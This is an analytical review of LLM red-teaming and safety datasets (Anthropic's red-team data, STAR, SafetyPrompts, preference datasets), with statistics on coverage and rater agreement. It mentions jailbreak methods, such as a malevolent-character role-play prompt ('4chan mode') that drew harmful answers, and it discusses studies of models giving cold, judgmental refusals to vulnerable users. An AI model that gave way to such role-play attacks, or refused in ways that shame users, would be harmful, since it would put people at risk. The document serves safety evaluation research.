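Anthropic's researchers saw no attacks that asked for harmful programs, although their models had trained partly on Python code, so the 626 hacking attacks presumably ask for advice. They also neither found nor considered copyright and trademark harms, which an earlier red team had examined for the image generator DALL·E 2, though 250 of the attacks in Anthropic's collection are about digital piracy. Staff who tested the models informally got harmful answers by asking a model to play a malevolent character, for example by entering "4chan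 mode", but the researchers say the released data contains no attacks of this kind. They suggest that more domain experts might have produced attacks involving code, and they doubt whether the workers knew enough chemistry to tell a working drug recipe from a useless one.

Some evidence suggests that reward models treat one of the thinner categories differently. Harandizadeh and colleagues found that, among the most successful attacks, Anthropic's reward model rated answers disclosing personal information as less harmful than answers in the two larger groups. This could be because it was trained on few such examples. But the model under attack had often invented the addresses it gave, so the milder scores may have been reasonable. Retraining a reward model with more of these examples would have helped to separate the two explanations, but the researchers did not do this.

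### How much people agreed about success

The reviewers also rated how successful each attack had been, using the same scale as the workers. With the attacker's own rating, this gives four ratings per attack, and their Fleiss's kappa was 0.32. This statistic compares the agreement among several raters with the agreement that chance would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{\bar{P} - \bar{P}_e}{1 - \bar{P}_e}$$

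Here $\bar{P}$ is the share of rating pairs that match, averaged over the attacks. $\bar{P}_e$ is the share that would match if everyone rated at random but used each rating as often as the real raters did. Fleiss's kappa has the same scale as Cohen's kappa.

Ganguli and colleagues do not report $\bar{P}$, the share of rating pairs that matched, but the workers' ratings allow an estimate. Across the whole collection, workers gave about 42% of attacks a rating of 0 and 23% a rating of 4, with between 11% and 13% at each rating in between. Random ratings in those proportions would match 27% of the time. If the reviewers used the scale in roughly the same way, a kappa of 0.32 means about half of their rating pairs matched.

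Fleiss's kappa counts a 3 and a 4 as the same amount of disagreement as a 0 and a 4, which is harsh for a scale like this. When the researchers counted 3 and 4 as success and everything else as failure, kappa rose to 0.49, or agreement on roughly 77% of pairs by the same estimate. Leaving out the attackers' own ratings raised it to 0.55. Ganguli and colleagues still call the agreement "poor to fair". Success rates for particular harms are therefore much less reliable than the counts of what people attempted.

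Later researchers have mostly used software to make this judgement, but the problem remains. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) gave eight automated judges the same 1,040 responses to harmful requests. All eight classified 918 as unsuccessful attacks and 10 as successful. They split on the other 112, which included 39 of the 48 responses that a human annotator had counted as successful.

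### Who wrote the attacks

Only 115 of the 324 workers answered a demographic survey. Of these, 94 (81.7%) were white, ten were Black, three were Asian and one was Hispanic. None was aged 18 to 24, only two were 65 or older, and 64% had a college degree. The paper's text gives slightly different figures, 79% white and 66% with a degree. The survey is weak evidence about the whole group because the other 209 workers could put the white share of all 324 anywhere from 29% to 94%.

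The survey was also anonymous, so the researchers could not link its answers to the attacks. About 50 workers made about 80% of the attacks, and readers cannot tell from the survey who they were.

One way to measure this concentration is the *effective number* of contributors. If worker $i$ made a share $p_i$ of the attacks, it is

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_i p_i^2}$$

The sum in the denominator is the chance that two attacks drawn at random (with replacement) come from the same worker. If all 324 had contributed equally, the effective number would be 324. Suppose instead that 50 workers shared 80% of the attacks equally, at 1.6% each, and the other 274 shared the remaining 20% equally, at about 0.07% each. Then

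$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{50 \times 0.016^2 + 274 \times 0.00073^2} \approx 77$$

The true figure must be lower if the rounded shares are right. The calculation assumes that workers within each group made equal numbers of attacks, which is rarely the case. Equal shares give the smallest sum of squares for a fixed total, and so the highest effective number. If ten of the 50 had made half of that group's attacks, the effective number would be about 50. Anyone with the released file can calculate the exact value from the worker numbers.

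The 50 busiest workers made about 620 attacks each on average, twice as many as the entire suicide topic contains. Any one of them could have doubled or tripled a rare category by focusing on it. The small counts in the table may therefore reflect a few workers' habits more than what users in general would attempt.

### STAR: assigning the harm in advance

An obvious way to keep workers from gathering around a few subjects is to assign the subjects. *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024) describes how Google DeepMind did this with 225 red-teamers, who held 8,360 conversations with one of its models in January 2024. A program wrote each set of instructions by filling in a template with up to five parameters: the safety rule to break, how adversarial to be (low, medium or high), the kind of use to imitate, a topic, and, for hate speech and stereotypes, a demographic group. The program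 might ask a worker to elicit a stereotype about Hispanic women while using the model for entertainment, but the worker still chose the topic. Conversations were also much longer than Anthropic's, averaging 16 turns, and Google paid people for their time, so they had no reason to rush.

STAR also matched annotators to subjects. Medical professionals judged the medical conversations, fact-checkers judged those about public affairs, and members of the targeted group judged hate speech and stereotypes. Two annotators rated each conversation on a four-point scale and explained their reasons. If their ratings differed by two or more points, a third person read both explanations and gave another rating.

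To see what the instructions had changed, the team took up to 4,000 conversations from each of four sources and sorted them all into 20 clusters. The sources were STAR, Anthropic's collection, a public contest at the hacker conference DEF CON in 2023, and conversations that real users had flagged because a model behaved badly. The table gives some of the clusters as shares of each source:

| Cluster | Anthropic | DEF CON | STAR | Flagged by users |
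|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with malicious acts | 21.2% | 0.9% | 1.0% | 0.4% |
| Creative writing and explicit sexual content | 16.3% | 1.9% | 1.6% | 4.8% |
| Gender and race bias | 3.7% | 1.2% | 25.5% | 2.1% |
| Racism | 2.0% | 2.1% | 16.2% | 1.7% |
| Medicine and wellness | 3.7% | 3.8% | 14.2% | 3.9% |
| Personal and financial data | 3.2% | 12.7% | 0.2% | 0.8% |
| Advice and recommendations | 0.5% | 0.4% | 1.3% | 30.1% |
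| Image analysis and software | 0.03% | 0.3% | 0% | 13.5% |

The STAR conversations largely covered the topics that the instructions assigned. The models, years and participants also differed, so the comparison isn't a clean experiment, but the instructions are probably why the share of gender and race bias rose from about 4% to 25%.

However, STAR did not spread the conversations more widely. The effective-number formula, applied to the 20 clusters, gives about 7 for STAR, 8 for Anthropic and 10 for DEF CON. Weidinger and colleagues claim improved coverage, but they also describe the benefit as more intentional control over the target area, which fits these numbers better. Within that area, STAR did cover combinations of race and gender fairly evenly, except for a few where Google could not recruit enough people. This let the team show that the model's failures on those combinations were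 not just the sum of its failures on race and on gender.

The last column of the table is more worrying. The advice and software clusters together contain 44% of the conversations that users flagged, but less than 1% of Anthropic's and just over 1% of STAR's. Users may have flagged many of these answers for being useless rather than harmful, and STAR did not let people upload files. The clusters may also partly reflect differences in writing style. Even so, none of the three red-teaming efforts seems to have spent much time on the ordinary requests that most often led users to complain.

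Annotators from the target group judged that the model had broken the hate speech rule in 50% of the conversations about their own group, compared with 41% for outside annotators. For stereotypes the gap was only 44% to 41%, which could easily be chance. (The paper's text gives 45% to 30% for the two rules combined, but its tables put the second figure at 38% or 39%.) Matching the attackers to the target group made no clear difference. Insiders got the model to break the assigned rule in 26% of their attempts, and outsiders in 29%.

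Agreement did not obviously improve either. STAR's annotators reached 0.47 on Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic similar to kappa, when their ratings were reduced to yes or no. This is close to Anthropic's 0.49. The annotators' written reasons explain some of the disagreement. For example, they differed on whether a story that describes a stereotype also promotes it. STAR's participants were younger and more varied than the people who answered Anthropic's survey, with 14% aged 18 to 24 and 24% Black. But they too all lived in the United States and attacked the model only in English.

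### Later collections

Two more recent datasets, both much smaller, take the assignment of harms further. *DarkPatterns-LLM* (2025) has 401 entries about manipulative behaviour by models, which has no topic of its own among the 38 in Anthropic's collection. It combines scenarios written by experts with simulated prompts and real model outputs, so it is only partly the work of human red-teamers. Its seven harm categories are nearly equal in size, from societal harm at 12.0% to legal and power harm at 17.2%, and the effective number of categories is 6.9 out of a possible 7. The even split ensures some coverage of harms such as economic harm (12.5%), but it reflects the builders' plan, not how often each harm occurs. With only 48 to 69 entries per category, the dataset is better suited to a quick test than to training.

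*Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026) recruited 20 people from stereotyped groups to draw out harmful behaviour themselves. In sessions of about 45 minutes, they made 82 attacks, of which the researchers judged 52 successful, 14 ambiguous and 16 unsuccessful. The attacks averaged 6.7 turns, and the longest ran to 26. The collection covers a single kind of harm by design. Participants found the work mentally demanding and emotionally taxing, which Anthropic's advice about risk tolerance was meant to prevent. Thousands of such attacks would be hard to collect responsibly.

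Of the 76 red-teaming papers that Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues reviewed, 53 reused an existing list of harms, drawing on sources that include Anthropic's 2022 collection, and only four proposed a new list. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who build or evaluate red-teaming datasets. They concluded that these practitioners tend to overlook the context of a conversation, the type of interaction and who the user is when thinking about risk.

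## A review of 144 open safety datasets

In *SafetyPrompts*, Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues (2024) reviewed 144 open datasets for testing or improving the safety of language models. Their list includes Anthropic's red-team collection and the base harmlessness part of HH-RLHF.

### How the team found the datasets

The team began in January 2024 with a website, SafetyPrompts.com, listing 44 datasets, most of which they already knew. They advertised it on Twitter and Reddit, and other researchers suggested 51 more. They then checked the references in the papers behind those 95 datasets, and in each new paper they found, which added another 49. Keyword searches were unsuitable because terms such as "language model" and "safety" return thousands of papers but still miss datasets whose authors never mention safety.

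The review may somewhat overstate the share of safety datasets that are in English, because searching English-language social media and following citations will tend to lead to English datasets. Röttger and colleagues accept that they probably missed some relevant datasets.

The review defines safety broadly. It includes datasets about social bias, toxic text, malicious requests, harmful advice and moral values, along with some about sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and power-seeking. It also includes *jailbreaks*, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. It leaves out images, audio, code-generation models, tests of general ability and most tests of factual accuracy. Each dataset had to be downloadable from GitHub or Hugging Face and to have appeared before 17 December 2024. The review largely leaves out harms done by AI agents, but *Taxonomy and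 Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) compares 40 benchmarks for them.

### What the datasets are for

The website is still a live catalogue. Röttger (2025), in *A Living Catalogue of Open Datasets for LLM Safety*, listed 149 datasets as of 4 April 2025. The table gives both counts by purpose:

| Purpose | Review, December 2024 | Catalogue, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Broad safety (several kinds of harm) | 53 (36.8%) | 55 (36.9%) |
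| Bias against social groups | 33 (22.9%) | 35 (23.5%) |
| Narrow safety (one specific problem) | 25 (17.4%) | 26 (17.4%) |
| Value alignment (moral and social views) | 23 (16.0%) | 23 (15.4%) |
| Other, such as moderation data | 10 (6.9%) | 10 (6.7%) |

The proportions have hardly changed, but the two columns differ by only five datasets. Two of those five came out in September and October 2024, so the review had missed them. Researchers published 59 of the 144 datasets in 2024 alone and seem unlikely to have suddenly stopped, so the small increase probably reflects how often the catalogue was updated.

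The review counts each dataset once, regardless of size. The smallest has 40 prompts, and the largest has 21.5 million multiple-choice questions generated by a program from answers to the World Values Survey. Six of the 144 datasets come from one 2024 paper. The counts therefore measure how often researchers built a certain kind of dataset, not how much text of that kind exists.

Most of the datasets contain prompts like those a user might type. Röttger and colleagues counted 88 made up of chat-style questions or instructions, 24 of multiple-choice questions and 9 of text to complete, an older format in which the model finishes a sentence or fills a gap. Multiple-choice questions are easy to score, but a model that can pick the safe answer from a list won't necessarily give it when a user asks.

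Of the 144 datasets, 113 (78.5%) are only in English and 10 only in Chinese. Arabic, Swedish, Hindi, Korean and French have one single-language dataset each, and the remaining 16 combine English with other languages. One of these covers 106 languages, but its test cases are machine translations from English.

### Tests and training data

Researchers built 112 of the 144 datasets (78%) solely to evaluate models. Only six (4%) contain examples of good interactions made specifically for training. That count somewhat understates the public training material, because developers also train on other datasets in the review, including BeaverTails and Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons.

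A typical safety test is a list of prompts with a rule for scoring the model's answers. It supplies the prompt $x$ that DPO needs, but not the preferred answer $y_w$ or the rejected answer $y_l$, so it can't contribute to the loss. A developer could generate answers to the prompts and train on those, but the test would then no longer measure how the model handles requests it hasn't seen.

If an audit finds few self-harm prompts in these datasets, it shows that researchers seldom test how models handle self-harm, but not how many good replies to suicidal users any particular model learned from. The two are probably related, though only indirectly. Developers who expect their model to be tested on a benchmark have a reason to collect training data on the same subjects. A harm that no benchmark includes can also go unnoticed, however the model was trained.

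Public tests are also not a very good guide to what companies test. Röttger and colleagues looked at the 29 model releases behind the top 50 entries on a popular leaderboard in July 2024. Developers reported quantitative safety results for 16 of them and used at least one open dataset for 13. Across all the releases, they used only 14 open safety datasets. The most common were TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions (eight releases), and BBQ, which tests for social bias (six). For 11 of the 16 releases with safety results, developers used undisclosed data of their own, and for three of these, those were the only safety results they reported. Company practice has probably changed since then.

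### Who writes the prompts

About half of the datasets (70) are handwritten, mostly by the researchers who published them. Another 26 come from templates. Of the 102 datasets released since the start of 2023, 21 consist entirely of prompts that a language model wrote, usually some version of GPT-3.5. Very few contain natural conversations with users.

Researchers who write harmful requests for a dataset tend to follow their own idea of what one looks like, which is a short, correctly spelled sentence that states the bad intention outright. Having a model write the requests doesn't necessarily help. A version of the open model Vicuna without the usual safeguards generated the 500 harmful instructions in AdvBench, a widely reused dataset from 2023. *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) points out that all of them are commands, although models can respond differently when the same request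 is phrased as a question. GPT-3.5 wrote the 200 questions in another dataset, HarmfulQ. Röttger and colleagues note that these resemble the questions in a human-written test, but that test may not reflect what users ask.

Templates make a dataset large but not very varied. HolisticBias, a bias dataset, has about 460,000 test cases built from 26 sentence templates. It can show, as intended, whether a model treats a long list of groups differently in the same sentence, but it is of little use for measuring bias in a long conversation about someone's job application.

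The people who created the datasets are also a fairly narrow group. Sixteen of the 20 organisations that contributed to the most datasets are American. Academic or non-profit researchers produced 69 of the datasets without industry co-authors. Researchers at such institutions don't usually have access to a product's traffic, so they have to imagine its users.

Many of the datasets are written with an attacker in mind. Since August 2023, researchers have published 13 datasets designed to break through safety training. Röttger and colleagues accept that these may represent sophisticated attackers well, but object that they leave out vulnerable people who mean no harm. For example, a list of obviously malicious commands doesn't include an ordinary question about calories from someone with an eating disorder. To answer that question well, a model would need to use information from earlier in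 the conversation.

### How prompts pass from one dataset to another

Researchers increasingly reuse prompts from earlier datasets. Of the 43 datasets published in 2023, 10 included earlier data. Of the 59 published in 2024, 34 did, with 10 drawn entirely from older datasets and 24 partly.

QHarm, a test set from 2024, takes all its prompts from the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF. Anyone who uses QHarm is therefore testing a model on what a small pool of mostly US-based workers thought to ask a much weaker model. A developer who has trained a model on HH-RLHF also needs to check that the training portion did not include the QHarm prompts, or the model may be tested on prompts it was trained on.

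Reuse can also span several datasets. According to Röttger, SG-Bench sampled prompts from four earlier datasets, including AdvBench and SALAD-Bench, and expanded them with templates and language models. SALAD-Bench had itself drawn on existing datasets. JailbreakBench also took some of its 100 prompts from AdvBench. SG-Bench and JailbreakBench therefore both go back in part to the output of one model in 2023, so when a model does well on both, the second result adds less evidence than it seems to.

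Röttger and colleagues see the increase in reuse as a sign of a maturing field. Shared prompts do make results easier to compare, and they save people from writing upsetting material again. But a new dataset made of old prompts adds to the count without adding any new situations, so the growth from 43 datasets to 59 in a year overstates how much coverage improved.

### Which harms are most common

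The most useful count across datasets comes from Xie and colleagues. To find out what ten earlier collections of harmful requests contained, they combined and subdivided the existing categories into a single scheme. GPT-4 then sorted the prompts into it. Four of the researchers read the prompts that did not fit, revised the scheme and repeated the process until they agreed it needed no more changes. The final scheme had 44 categories.

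Fraud, hacking, sexually explicit content and social stereotypes were the most over-represented. Self-harm prompts were about a third as common as fraud prompts. Prompts about violations of personal privacy and crimes involving animals were also rare. To correct the imbalance, the team built a benchmark with exactly ten prompts in each category. They had to write many new prompts because the older datasets did not have enough.

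The builders' initial lists of categories may explain part of this pattern. Of the 17 earlier datasets that Xie and colleagues describe in an appendix, six have a main category that names fraud, but only two have one that names suicide or self-harm, though others may put such prompts under "physical harm". These lists get reused along with the prompts. HEx-PHI, from 2023, has 11 categories, including malware, political campaigning and tailored financial advice, but none for self-harm. HarmEval, from February 2025, has the same 11. Röttger notes that HarmEval's machine-written prompts were based on the usage policies of OpenAI and Meta. Usage policies mostly cover what customers must not do, so datasets based on them probably favour crime and abuse over situations in which the user is at risk.

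The ten datasets are a small share of those available, and the comparison leaves out the specialised bias datasets. Bias is the only harm with its own group in the SafetyPrompts review, and 14 of the 25 datasets published up to 2021 were about it. It may well be the harm that researchers test most, measured by number of datasets.

Other comparisons give different rankings. *Surfacing Semantic Orthogonality Across Model Safety Benchmarks* (2025) used clustering to compare several benchmarks and found that one from the company GretelAI concentrated on privacy and another, WildGuardMix, on self-harm. Both subjects were rare in Xie and colleagues' count, but a developer can find them by choosing the right dataset. Krasnodębska, Dziewulska and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of Large Language Models Beyond English*, reviewed 43 papers and found that toxicity was the most common subject, citing 21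 papers on it.

It is also unclear how common each harm should be in a dataset. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) takes rough frequencies from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. Sexual content made up 5.9%, violence and extremism 0.8%, hate and toxicity 0.14%, and self-harm 0.05%. Sexual content was more than a hundred times as common as self-harm in WildChat, but only about three times as common in the ten datasets. By the coverage ratio, the datasets over-represent self-harm compared with sexual content.

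That isn't a good reason to remove self-harm prompts, since one bad answer to a suicidal user can do more damage than many explicit stories. WildChat's users are also not a random sample, as Yu and colleagues acknowledge. But the comparison shows that "under-represented" can mean rarer than other harms, rarer than in real use, or rarer than the harm's severity warrants, and Xie and colleagues measured only the first.

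Yu and colleagues used the same frequencies to reinterpret test scores. They multiplied the share of harmful requests that a model fails to refuse by how often such requests occur:

$$\text{estimated frequency} = (1 - \text{refusal rate}) \times \text{prevalence}$$

Claude 3 Haiku, a 2024 model, refused about 81% of the requests for sexual content in one benchmark and 85% of those about violence and extremism. But after the adjustment, the estimated frequency of sexual content was 1.15% of queries, nearly ten times the 0.12% for violence and extremism. (The paper's main table swaps the results for these two categories, but its appendix lists them correctly.) The calculation assumes that users' requests are about as hard to refuse as the benchmark's, which may not be true, and it doesn't account for severity.

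### Why totals across datasets are unreliable

Adding up harm categories from different datasets requires deciding which labels mean the same thing. *SalamahBench* (2026), which describes a safety benchmark for Arabic, publishes these decisions in full. It maps several datasets onto the hazard categories of MLCommons, an industry consortium. One of these datasets, Microsoft's RTP-LX, labels insults and microaggressions separately. *SalamahBench* counts the insults as hate speech and the microaggressions as "non-harm".

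Suppose a dataset has 100 insults, 100 microaggressions and 100 open attacks on an ethnic group. Under the SalamahBench rules, it contains 200 examples of hate speech and 100 harmless texts. Someone else might reasonably count the insults as harassment and the microaggressions as discrimination, which would leave 100 examples of hate speech and no harmless texts. This change in labeling rules alone would halve the total for hate speech and raise the share of harmful material from two thirds to 100%.

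Sometimes a dataset's label doesn't match any single category. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets (2026)* found at least ten labelling schemes that were not equivalent. One Hausa dataset has a single label for offensive text that covers both hate speech and harassment, so the auditors recorded it under both. This is a sensible way to avoid missing a harm, but the category totals can then add up to more than the number of texts. Krasnodębska and colleagues found schemes with one to 44 categories, and concluded that the differences in names and definitions make datasets hard to merge.

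Relabelling can also change which prompts count as harmful. For *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) took candidate prompts from SORRY-Bench and a collection of real conversations, relabelled them with the 14 categories of Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, and kept only those labelled unsafe. The final set has 132 prompts from SORRY-Bench and 68 from real users. This filter would have removed any SORRY-Bench prompt that Xie and colleagues considered unsafe but Llama Guard did not label unsafe.

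Differences between benchmarks can even reverse the safety ranking of two models. On SORRY-Bench, Vicuna 13B complied with 32% of harmful requests and a Mistral model with 67%. On SALAD-Bench, 54% of Vicuna's answers were unsafe, compared with only 20% of the Mistral model's. Xie and colleagues warn against comparing the figures directly, because the benchmarks differ in prompts, settings and scoring as well as categories. Even so, a developer looking for the safer of these two models would choose a different one depending on the benchmark.

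### More recent reviews

The largest review since SafetyPrompts is probably by Yu and colleagues, who examined 210 safety benchmarks. They found that 68% relied on single-turn interactions and 89% used a fixed set of test data. In 81%, the researchers chose in advance which known risks to test, which leaves little chance of discovering new ones. These figures can't show whether the field has changed since 2024, because the 210 include benchmarks for other kinds of AI, such as medical imaging systems, and the team recorded different properties from those in SafetyPrompts. The figures also don't update the share of datasets that are only in English, for which Krasnodębska and colleagues still cited the 78.5% from SafetyPrompts in March 2026.

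Yu and colleagues also found that 79% of the benchmarks mainly reported pass or fail rates, and that only 36 of the 210 distinguished between levels of severity. This limits what a test can reveal even when it has the right prompts. SORRY-Bench includes a request for suicide instructions from someone who is tired of life, but its scoring records only whether the model gives substantial help, so a cold refusal passes just as one that offers support does.

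Li and colleagues studied this neglected side of safety by examining how 16 models refused their 200 prompts. The refusals were mostly explicit and often morally judgmental. The models offered safer alternatives but seldom softened their refusals the way people do with each other. The researchers worry that such refusals could shame or provoke users in sensitive situations, though they did not measure how users reacted.

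## Five preference datasets used to train open models

Most of the safety datasets in the previous section lack the paired answers that DPO needs. Developers of open models often get such pairs from general-purpose preference datasets. Djuhera and colleagues compared five popular ones, sample by sample:

| Dataset | Size | Prompts and answers | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| TuluDPO | 272,898 pairs | Prompts from several existing collections, answers from a pool of open and proprietary models | GPT-4o |
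| UltraFeedback | Over 60,000 prompts | Prompts from public instruction datasets, answers from 17 models | GPT-4 |
| Code-Preference-Pairs | Over 55,000 pairs | Coding problems, each with a working program and a version with inserted bugs | None (the working version always wins) |
| ORPO | 44,218 pairs | Prompts and answers from existing preference datasets | Inherited from its sources, minus low-scoring answers |
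| HelpSteer2 | 10,681 prompts | Prompts mainly from ShareGPT, a site where users post their ChatGPT conversations | More than 1,000 people |

HelpSteer2, the smallest, is the only one that relies mainly on human judges.

### How the datasets overlap

*Tulu 3* (2024), the technical report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, gives the sources of TuluDPO's prompts. About 43% had already appeared in the examples the model learned to imitate before preference training. Another 24% are older instructions with an added constraint, such as starting every sentence with the letter g. UltraFeedback supplied 15%, and WildChat, the collection of real ChatGPT conversations, supplied 10%. The remaining 7% are synthetic prompts based on invented personas.

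TuluDPO includes 41,635 prompts from UltraFeedback, about two thirds of UltraFeedback's total. The Tulu team kept only the prompts and generated new answers and judgements, but Djuhera and colleagues found that the old and new answers to the same prompt differ mostly in style. ORPO draws heavily on datasets from the company Argilla, which publishes its own version of UltraFeedback, so ORPO probably contains many of the same prompts. UltraFeedback and Code-Preference-Pairs both draw on Evol-Instruct, in which a language model rewrites instructions to make them harder. Because of this overlap, if TuluDPO, UltraFeedback and ORPO all have few prompts of some kind, that is weaker evidence than three independent samples would provide.

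Combining overlapping datasets may also add less than their sizes suggest. The Tulu team found that models improved as the number of unique prompts grew. But when it expanded UltraFeedback from 64,000 to 383,000 pairs by matching the existing answers in new ways, average performance stayed about the same.

### What the model judges rewarded

For each TuluDPO prompt, GPT-4o rated four answers from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, instruction following, honesty and truthfulness. The answer with the highest average became the preferred one, and a random answer with a lower average became the rejected one. UltraFeedback covers the same four qualities. Neither dataset rates harmlessness, although a refusal can still win if the judge considers it the more helpful or honest answer.

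As in HH-RLHF, a preferred answer in TuluDPO isn't necessarily a good one. The Tulu team used a program to check about 66,000 pairs with added constraints, and only about 26,000 of the preferred answers met them. Training on the checked pairs helped little, so the final mix contains 65,530 unchecked ones. If the same failure rate applies to those, about 40,000 preferred answers, or 15% of the dataset, break an instruction in the prompt.

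### Which tasks dominate

Djuhera and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, assign every sample to one of 12 task categories. The table shows the ten most relevant here, leaving out Code-Preference-Pairs, which is all code:

| Task | TuluDPO | UltraFeedback | ORPO | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information seeking | 38.3% | 49.1% | 37.6% | 50.8% |
| Mathematics | 16.7% | 3.6% | 28.9% | 3.3% |
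| Coding | 12.4% | 13.4% | 8.5% | 5.2% |
| Creative writing | 9.8% | 6.3% | 4.9% | 8.6% |
| Reasoning | 9.1% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 3.4% |
| Advice | 3.1% | 3.9% | 4.4% | 6.8% |
| Planning | 1.9% | 3.4% | 3.5% | 6.0% |
| Brainstorming | 2.1% | 3.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% |
| Editing | 1.6% | 2.4% | 1.2% | 2.8% |
| Role play | 1.5% | 1.5% | 1.4% | 5.1% |

By the effective-number formula from the red-team section, the 12 categories amount to between 3.5 and 4.7 equal ones, depending on the dataset.

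Creative writing and brainstorming together make up 7% to 14% of each dataset. They made up about 57% of InstructGPT's customer prompts, so the coverage ratio for these tasks would be 0.13 to 0.25. The comparison is rough because the two category schemes differ and OpenAI's customers at that time may not resemble today's users, but the gap is so large that different definitions probably don't explain all of it.

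HelpSteer2 has the largest share of planning, brainstorming, editing and role play, at 19% in total compared with 7% for TuluDPO. This may be because its prompts come mainly from conversations that people had chosen to share. But TuluDPO is much bigger, so it has more role-play pairs, about 4,100 compared with 540 in HelpSteer2.

The scheme also has no category for pairs that test whether a model obeys an explicit constraint, which make up about 35% of TuluDPO by its builders' counts. It spreads them across creative writing, information seeking and other tasks.

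### How far to trust the labels

Djuhera and colleagues chose Llama as the labeller partly because of their earlier work in *Fixing It in Post* (Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues, 2025). There they labelled two fine-tuning datasets in a similar way and compared Llama with Alibaba's Qwen2 72B on samples of 30,000. Qwen rated far more prompts "excellent". The team preferred Llama because its ratings were more spread out and because the labelling software had been developed with models of the same family. Neither reason shows that Llama's labels match those careful human readers would assign.

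The published figures are also inconsistent in places. The table above follows the full breakdown in the appendix, which agrees with the main text, but another table in the same paper lists information seeking as 48.6% of TuluDPO instead of 38.3%, and mathematics as 5.3% instead of 16.7%. Factual questions are the largest category either way, but differences of a percentage point or two between small categories mean little.

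The Tulu 3 fine-tuning mix, one of the datasets in *Fixing It in Post*, allows a rough check of the language and safety labels because its sources are known. Many of TuluDPO's prompts come from this mix. About 10% of the mix comes from Aya, a multilingual collection, and 12% from datasets about safety and when to refuse. In *Fixing It in Post*, 95% of the mix is labeled English and 97% is labeled safe.

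The safety figure may be right, because safety datasets often include harmless requests that look dangerous, and a classifier may rate a harmful request as safe if the model refused it. We therefore can't tell from a "97% safe" label how much of a dataset concerns safety. The language figure is harder to explain, because even if every non-English sample in the mix came from Aya, the labeller must have classified about half of Aya's samples as English.

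Djuhera and colleagues report that TuluDPO, one of the five preference datasets, is about 88% English, with French and German the most common other languages. The other four are 96% to 99% English. They rate between 95% and 98% of the samples as safe. These figures don't show how many of the remaining samples concern particular harms, such as self-harm or fraud. Anyone can use the team's released labels to count the samples that are both unsafe and non-English.

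The reward model used to check the recorded preferences was trained partly on UltraFeedback, one of the datasets being checked. Its scores still contradicted at least a fifth of UltraFeedback's preferences. This fits other evidence that those preferences are noisy. People agreed with GPT-4's judgements only 59% to 68% of the time.

Filtering prompts by quality labels can also reduce coverage. In one conversation, the labeller marked the prompt down partly because the user had typed "Jhonny" instead of "Johnny". In another, the first message was vague, but the user clarified it later and the conversation still got full marks. Real users often make typing errors and ask vague questions. When Djuhera and colleagues combined the five datasets into a smaller one, UltraMix, they kept mostly prompts rated "good" or "excellent". That would remove much of HelpSteer2, where 35% of the prompts received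 a lower rating.

### Single questions and conversations

Code-Preference-Pairs compares two versions of a program, and UltraFeedback compares answers to individual instructions, so both are essentially single-turn. Djuhera and colleagues did not count the exchanges per sample in the five preference datasets, so the best available guide for TuluDPO is the fine-tuning mix that supplied many of its prompts. *Fixing It in Post* found that 95.5% of that mix is single-turn, 1.8% has exactly one follow-up question, and each greater length accounts for less than 0.8%.

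About 23% of editing samples are multi-turn, compared with 17% of role-play samples, 8% of advice samples and 0.5% of mathematics samples. If TuluDPO follows the same pattern, about 640 of its roughly 273,000 pairs involve a multi-turn conversation in which someone asks for advice. The real number could be higher because a tenth of the prompts come from WildChat, where longer conversations are more common than in a collection of maths problems.

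The amount of text also suggests that the conversations are short. TuluDPO contains about 216 million Llama tokens, or roughly 790 per pair. Since each pair has two answers, a prompt with one answer probably averages about 400 tokens, or 300 English words. Some conversations are surely much longer, but the Tulu team and Djuhera and colleagues both limited sequences to 2,048 tokens during DPO (1,024 for one small model), so a very long conversation would not have fit.

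By contrast, about 70% of SmolTalk, the other dataset in *Fixing It in Post*, is multi-turn. However, its largest part is synthetic conversations with exactly three exchanges. SmolTalk also has no rejected answers, so it can't be used directly for DPO.

### Do language and safety matter for performance?

Djuhera and colleagues left language and safety out of their recipe for UltraMix because, they write, neither is significantly correlated with performance after training. They cite *Fixing It in Post* for this, but that study reports a negligible correlation with data quality, meaning automatic ratings of the prompts and answers, not with the performance of a model trained on them.

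Even the correlation with quality is weak evidence, because nearly all the samples have the same label. For a yes-or-no label, the ordinary correlation coefficient is

$$r = \frac{\bar{q}_1 - \bar{q}_0}{s}\sqrt{p(1-p)}$$

where $p$ is the share of samples with the label, $\bar{q}_1$ and $\bar{q}_0$ are the average quality of samples with and without it, and $s$ is the standard deviation of quality across all samples. Suppose 3% of samples are unsafe and their average quality is half a standard deviation lower than that of the rest. That is a substantial gap, but the correlation would be only about −0.09, which is easy to dismiss as negligible.

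The benchmarks are a bigger problem because none measures how well a model answers in other languages or whether it refuses dangerous requests. Djuhera and colleagues trained eight models on each dataset and tested them on 14 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, common sense, instruction following, mathematics and code. TruthfulQA, which covers popular misconceptions, is the closest to a safety test, but UltraFeedback took some of its prompts from TruthfulQA. The Tulu team removed those prompts before using UltraFeedback.

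The results for Code-Preference-Pairs show why the choice of benchmarks matters. Training on this dataset raised Llama 3.1 8B's score on HumanEval, a coding benchmark, from 57.9% to 70.7%. It also lowered the model's scores on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, from 55.0% to 45.1%, and on WinoGrande, a test of common sense, from 76.4% to 69.9%. Qwen 2.5 7B lost about three points on WinoGrande and none on ARC-Challenge. The researchers found these declines only because they tested those abilities. These benchmarks would not have revealed whether training on almost entirely English data had made the models worse at French.

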